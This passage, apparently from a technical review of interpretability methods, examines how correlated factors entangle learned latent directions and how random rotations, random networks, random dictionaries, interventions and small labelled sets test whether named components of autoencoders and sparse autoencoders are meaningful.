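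Esser and colleagues show a matching result on photographs of celebrities. They moved four faces along their beard direction, and three of them also changed apparent gender. They attribute this to the strong correlation between beards and gender in the data. Their direction came from averaging examples instead of from a single component, and the photo collection above shows how averaging can cause the problem. All of its bearded people are men, but so are a third of its people without beards. Let a be the change in the average code from being male, and b the further change from having a beard. The difference between the two averages is then

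b + (1 − 1/3)a = b + ⅔a.

The supposed beard direction contains two thirds of the male direction. Comparing bearded men only with beardless men would give b alone, but the user would have to suspect the problem and label sex as well.

### What models learn from correlated factors

Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020), in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, studied this conflict in 4,260 models. Their example is foot length and body height, which a model may combine into a single "size" component. They prove that if the factors are dependent, the model's prior is a product of separate densities, and a smooth invertible map connects the two distributions, then every model with the best possible likelihood is entangled. This is worse than the impossibility theorem of Locatello and colleagues, in which the correct and incorrect solutions have the same likelihood,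 because here the correct solution has a lower likelihood than the incorrect ones.

In each of several image collections, they correlated one pair of factors and sampled the rest uniformly. The number σ sets how far the pair can stray from a straight-line relationship, relative to the range of values, so a smaller σ means a stronger correlation. They trained the same six kinds of variational autoencoder as in the 12,000-model study. The table gives the average entanglement score of the correlated pair, where lower is better.

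| Correlated pair | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.4 | σ = 0.7 | No correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D: object size and viewing angle | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| dSprites: orientation and horizontal position | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| MPI3D: two movements of a robot arm | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.16 |

The effect is large on Shapes3D and small on the other two. Of the 180 models trained on the strongly correlated Shapes3D data, even the one with the best disentanglement score had two components that mixed size and angle. One followed the main trend, along which size and angle change together, and the other followed the smaller variation across that trend. A user who looked only at the first could reasonably call it "size". Träuble and colleagues also found that standard scores, which average over all factors, did not reveal this kind of mixing.

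The same model could reconstruct combinations of size and angle that never occurred in training, and the codes for these combinations extended the pattern of the training codes in a regular way. The model had therefore kept the information needed to separate size from angle, but its axes did not align with these two factors.

Later work drops independence to avoid the conflict. *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support* (2022) encourages the components to take all combinations of their values, however often each combination occurs. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* relies on a similar assumption. This allows size and viewing angle to be correlated, but the photo collection above violates the assumption because it contains no bearded women.

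### Random directions can look meaningful

A convincing name for a component does not show that the component is more meaningful than a random direction in the latent space. Szegedy and colleagues found the images that most strongly activated single units in a digit classifier and in the photograph classifier AlexNet, then did the same for random directions. The top images for a random direction seemed to have as much in common as those for a single unit. They concluded that meaning lies in the space as a whole and not in its individual coordinates.

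The disc example shows how this can happen. Suppose a component blends position and colour at 45 degrees, and both factors are standard normal. The 0.1 per cent of discs with the highest values are on average 2.4 standard deviations further right and 2.4 standard deviations bluer than the mean. These discs look alike, and a viewer could easily name the component "blue". Discs with moderate values, some blue and some red, would reveal the mixture, but the viewer never sees them. Szegedy and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not explain how the network behaves on the rest of its inputs.

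Bau and colleagues tested the same idea with their labelled regions and got the opposite result. They applied a random rotation to the 256 units of AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer. The number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80 per cent, and smaller rotations reduced it less. The rotation removes no information, since the next layer can undo it. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) repeated the full rotation ten times on networks trained on two datasets, and the number of concepts fell for both. Retraining the later layers improved accuracy by a similar amount on the original and rotated codes.

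The two findings are compatible because the tests differ in difficulty. A random direction can have similar-looking top images and still fail to match any labelled concept across a whole dataset. The effect of rotation also depends on the network's architecture. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) ran the rotation test on ResNet-50 with and without a ReLU, the function that sets negative values to zero, at the layer's output. Rotation reduced the number of interpretable units only in the version with the ReLU. In ConvNeXt, which also lacks a ReLU there, rotation increased the number. Before rotation, both networks without the ReLU had far fewer units that matched a concept than the network with it.

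This suggests that a network's own axes are meaningful partly because the ReLU acts on each coordinate separately. A Gaussian flow's loss does not single out its axes in this way, so anyone who names the flow's components should check whether a random rotation of them is just as easy to name. Nelson and colleagues made a similar comparison between ICA and random rotations in microscopy.

### Names from untrained networks

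Another control replaces the trained network with one whose weights are random. *Look, Listen and Learn* (2017) did this for a pair of networks that learned from unlabelled video and sound. The trained vision network had a unit with a strong preference for each of 10 kinds of action, out of 34, and the trained audio network had one for each of 11. Each random network had such a unit for only one kind of action.

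Sparse autoencoders are harder to test in this way. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson et al., 2025) trained them on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. A language model named 100 entries from each autoencoder's dictionary, then used the names to judge whether marked words in a passage had activated an entry. In many settings, the names for the random networks scored about as well as those for the trained ones.

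The likely reason is that text already has a sparse structure, which a random network largely preserves. If an input is a sparse mixture x = Dz, then multiplying it by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z.

The directions change from D to WD, but the coefficients z stay the same. A dictionary can therefore contain an entry for a particular word even when the network is untrained. The entry's name would correctly describe when the entry activates, but would not be evidence that the network had learned anything. In a control where each word received a new random vector every time it occurred, the scores fell to near chance.

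Heap and colleagues did find that each entry in random networks tended to activate on one or a few distinct words or word parts, while entries in later layers of trained networks activated on a wider range. Name scores also differed more clearly between trained and random networks in the smallest Pythia models. Heap and colleagues cite earlier studies that found clear differences between trained and random networks in one-layer language models and chess models. They conclude only that a high average score is insufficient evidence of learned features.

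*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for features in the raw coordinates of language models, without training a dictionary. Its average scores were 0.76 to 0.84 for three trained models and 0.60 to 0.68 for random versions. An unsupervised search with 200 attempts per random model found nothing in two of them. In the third, it found one group of words with no common meaning, including "widely", "itched" and "installed". These results are compatible with those of Heap and colleagues, because a dictionary can undo some of the random mixing that remains in a single raw coordinate.

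### Names from random dictionaries

Korznikov and colleagues used a trained network and randomised parts of the sparse autoencoder instead. One version had fixed random dictionary directions, and another had a fixed random encoder. In a third, the dictionary directions could change during training, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

The third version nearly matched ordinary training. Its names had an average score of 0.88, compared with 0.90, and its entries worked as well or better in a test of editing facts. Korznikov and colleagues take this as evidence that current scores cannot establish that features are meaningful. But a direction can still change substantially in training while keeping a cosine of 0.8 with its starting vector. It can combine 0.8 of that vector with 0.6 of any perpendicular unit vector, so training can give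 it a cosine of 0.6 with a new feature. By comparison, two random directions in the 2,304-dimensional codes they used typically have a cosine of about 0.02.

The results for the fully random parts are therefore more informative, and they are mixed. In one comparison, reconstruction explained 85 per cent of the variance after ordinary training, 58 per cent with random directions and 60 per cent with a random encoder. Both random versions were also worse than ordinary training at editing facts. But random directions matched ordinary training at predicting a concept from the single best entry, with 70 per cent accuracy. Korznikov and colleagues explain that among tens of thousands of entries, some will correlate with any given concept by chance.

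They also generated data from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. When some features were much more common than others, four kinds of sparse autoencoder each explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features and the other three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent.

A name can also be accurate but too general. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) found that, in a large public collection of names written by experts, 82.1 per cent of entries shared their name with another entry. Scores that test one entry at a time cannot detect this. If two entries respond to plural nouns in different contexts, "plural nouns" may score well for both. The paper recommends also testing whether a name distinguishes its entry from others.

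### What each test can establish

| Test | What a good result supports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting new inputs | The name fits more than the examples that suggested it | A correlated concept might fit as well |
| Difficult counterexamples | The name fits better than the alternatives tested | Alternatives that nobody tested |
| New seeds or new data | The component is not an accident of one training run | A mixture can also be stable |
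| Random rotations | These axes are easier to name than arbitrary ones | An axis may still mix factors |
| A random network | The structure depends on what the network learned | The name may be wrong |
| Interventions | Editing the component has the predicted effect | The network may normally work differently |
| A small labelled set | The component follows the concept when other labelled concepts stay fixed | Concepts without labels |

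Lamsiyah and colleagues consider the evidence for a feature's name weak if it comes only from selected examples that activate the feature, and moderate if the name can be used to make correct predictions on new examples. For stronger evidence, they require difficult counterexamples and a name that distinguishes the feature from similar ones.

The photo collection shows why the counterexamples matter. Suppose a component is on for every man and off for every woman, but someone has named it "beard". If half the people in a test set are bearded men and two thirds of the beardless people are women, the component classifies 83 per cent of people correctly, although it encodes only sex. If the test uses only men, half of them bearded, its accuracy falls to 50 per cent, which is chance.

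The direction of prediction also matters. If we instead use the name to predict whether the component is on, we are right for a quarter of the men and all of the women. The average is 62.5 per cent, so the false name looks much less convincing on this test. Automatic naming usually predicts in this direction, while tests that look for the best entry for a known concept predict the concept from the entry.

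Retraining on different data is a harder test than changing the random seed, because the correlations between concepts may change. Comparing runs on the same data would not reveal that a component mixes beards with sex, because the two are correlated in the same way in every run. Peng and colleagues trained sparse dictionaries on five collections of text and found that 26 to 59 per cent of features were shared between pairs of collections. For principal component analysis, the figure was mostly zero and never above 15 per cent.

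### What interventions can miss

Intervening on a component tests whether it affects the output, which prediction alone cannot show. For a classifier of coloured digits, Esser and colleagues used image pairs to define a digit factor and a colour factor, then let one factor at a time drift at random. The classifier's predictions changed a lot when the digit factor drifted but hardly at all when the colour factor did. This is good evidence that the classifier mostly ignores colour.

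Sparse autoencoders need extra care because they do not rebuild codes exactly. If a user edits the coefficients and substitutes the rebuilt code, the output may change because of the edit or because of the reconstruction error. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend adding only the change to the original code h:

h′ = h + (a₁′ − a₁)d₁ + … + (a_K′ − a_K)d_K.

An invertible flow does not have this problem, because T⁻¹ returns an unedited code exactly.

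Even a successful edit can be misleading. Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss a 2024 counterexample by Makelov and colleagues, which a code with two coordinates can illustrate. The first coordinate is 1 when a concept is present and −1 when it is absent, but it has no effect on the next layer. The second coordinate is the network's output, and it is zero for every natural input. Changing the position of the code (−1, 0) along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2 to match that of (1, 0) gives (0, 1), so the output changes from 0 to 1. The edit works through a route that the network never uses on natural inputs, so it doesn't show that the diagonal normally carries the concept to the output.

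Removing a component can also make it look unused when the network does use it. If the network has two routes to the same answer, removing a component from one of them may have no visible effect.

### How little supervision has been enough

*Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels* (2019) found that, on benchmark data, a very small labelled set is largely enough for standard disentanglement scores to pick out well-disentangled models from those trained without labels. Locatello and colleagues could not do this reliably without any labels. Using the labels in training as well gave better results. Both approaches also worked well with noisy or incomplete labels.

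*Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* (2021) considers 100 to 1,000 labelled images practical in many settings. One hundred images are about 0.01 per cent of dSprites and 0.02 per cent of Shapes3D. The thesis also tests labels rounded to at most five values, labels with a 10 per cent chance of being random, and labels for only two factors. The images in dSprites and Shapes3D are rendered from a known list of factors, but for ordinary photographs the user would first have to decide which factors to label.

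Labels can also repair a trained model. Träuble and colleagues used them to find the two components that mixed size with viewing angle, fitted a linear regression to predict the two factors from those components, and replaced the components with the predictions. The entanglement score fell from 0.38 to 0.17 with 100 labels, and only to 0.15 with 10,000. Linear regression can fail if the factors are spread over more than two components, or if a factor such as object colour has no natural order. Nonlinear regression helps in some of these cases.

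Träuble and colleagues also trained 360 models on pairs of images that differed in one randomly chosen factor, without labeling which one. Many of these models reached perfect disentanglement scores despite the correlation. Even a small difference can be informative. But this method uses pairs throughout training, so it needs many of them and is better suited to pairs taken from video than to pairs collected by hand.

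The sketch method of Esser and colleagues avoids manual collection, since it needs only two drawings per concept. A style-transfer program applies both styles to each training image, which gives three pairs per image: the original with each of the two styled versions, and the styled versions with each other. The training loss for pairs splits the code into blocks of components. If two images share a concept, its block in the second image should follow

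u_F′ = σu_F + √(1 − σ²) · η,

where η is standard normal noise and σ is a correlation between 0 and 1. All other blocks should be independent between the two images. For pairs that differ in the concept, as the sketch pairs do, the roles are reversed.

Unlike the label-free Gaussian loss, this loss can change when a rotation mixes the concept's block with other blocks. A rotation within the block doesn't change it, so the name applies to the block as a whole, not to any single component. In a 64-component autoencoder of coloured digits, the method assigned 12 components to the digit and 19 to its colour.

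The choice of pairs can matter more than their number. In the photo collection, two bearded people are always both men, so a block trained on such pairs would learn to represent sex as well as beards. Photographs of the same man before and after shaving would separate the two. A small labelled set can also check the result. A random sample of 100 people would contain about 10 bearded men, 30 beardless men and 60 women. Comparing the bearded men with the beardless men shows whether a component responds to beards when sex stays fixed, and comparing the beardless men with the women shows whether it responds to sex when nobody has a beard. Because the collection contains no bearded women, labelling more of it cannot show how the component responds to them.
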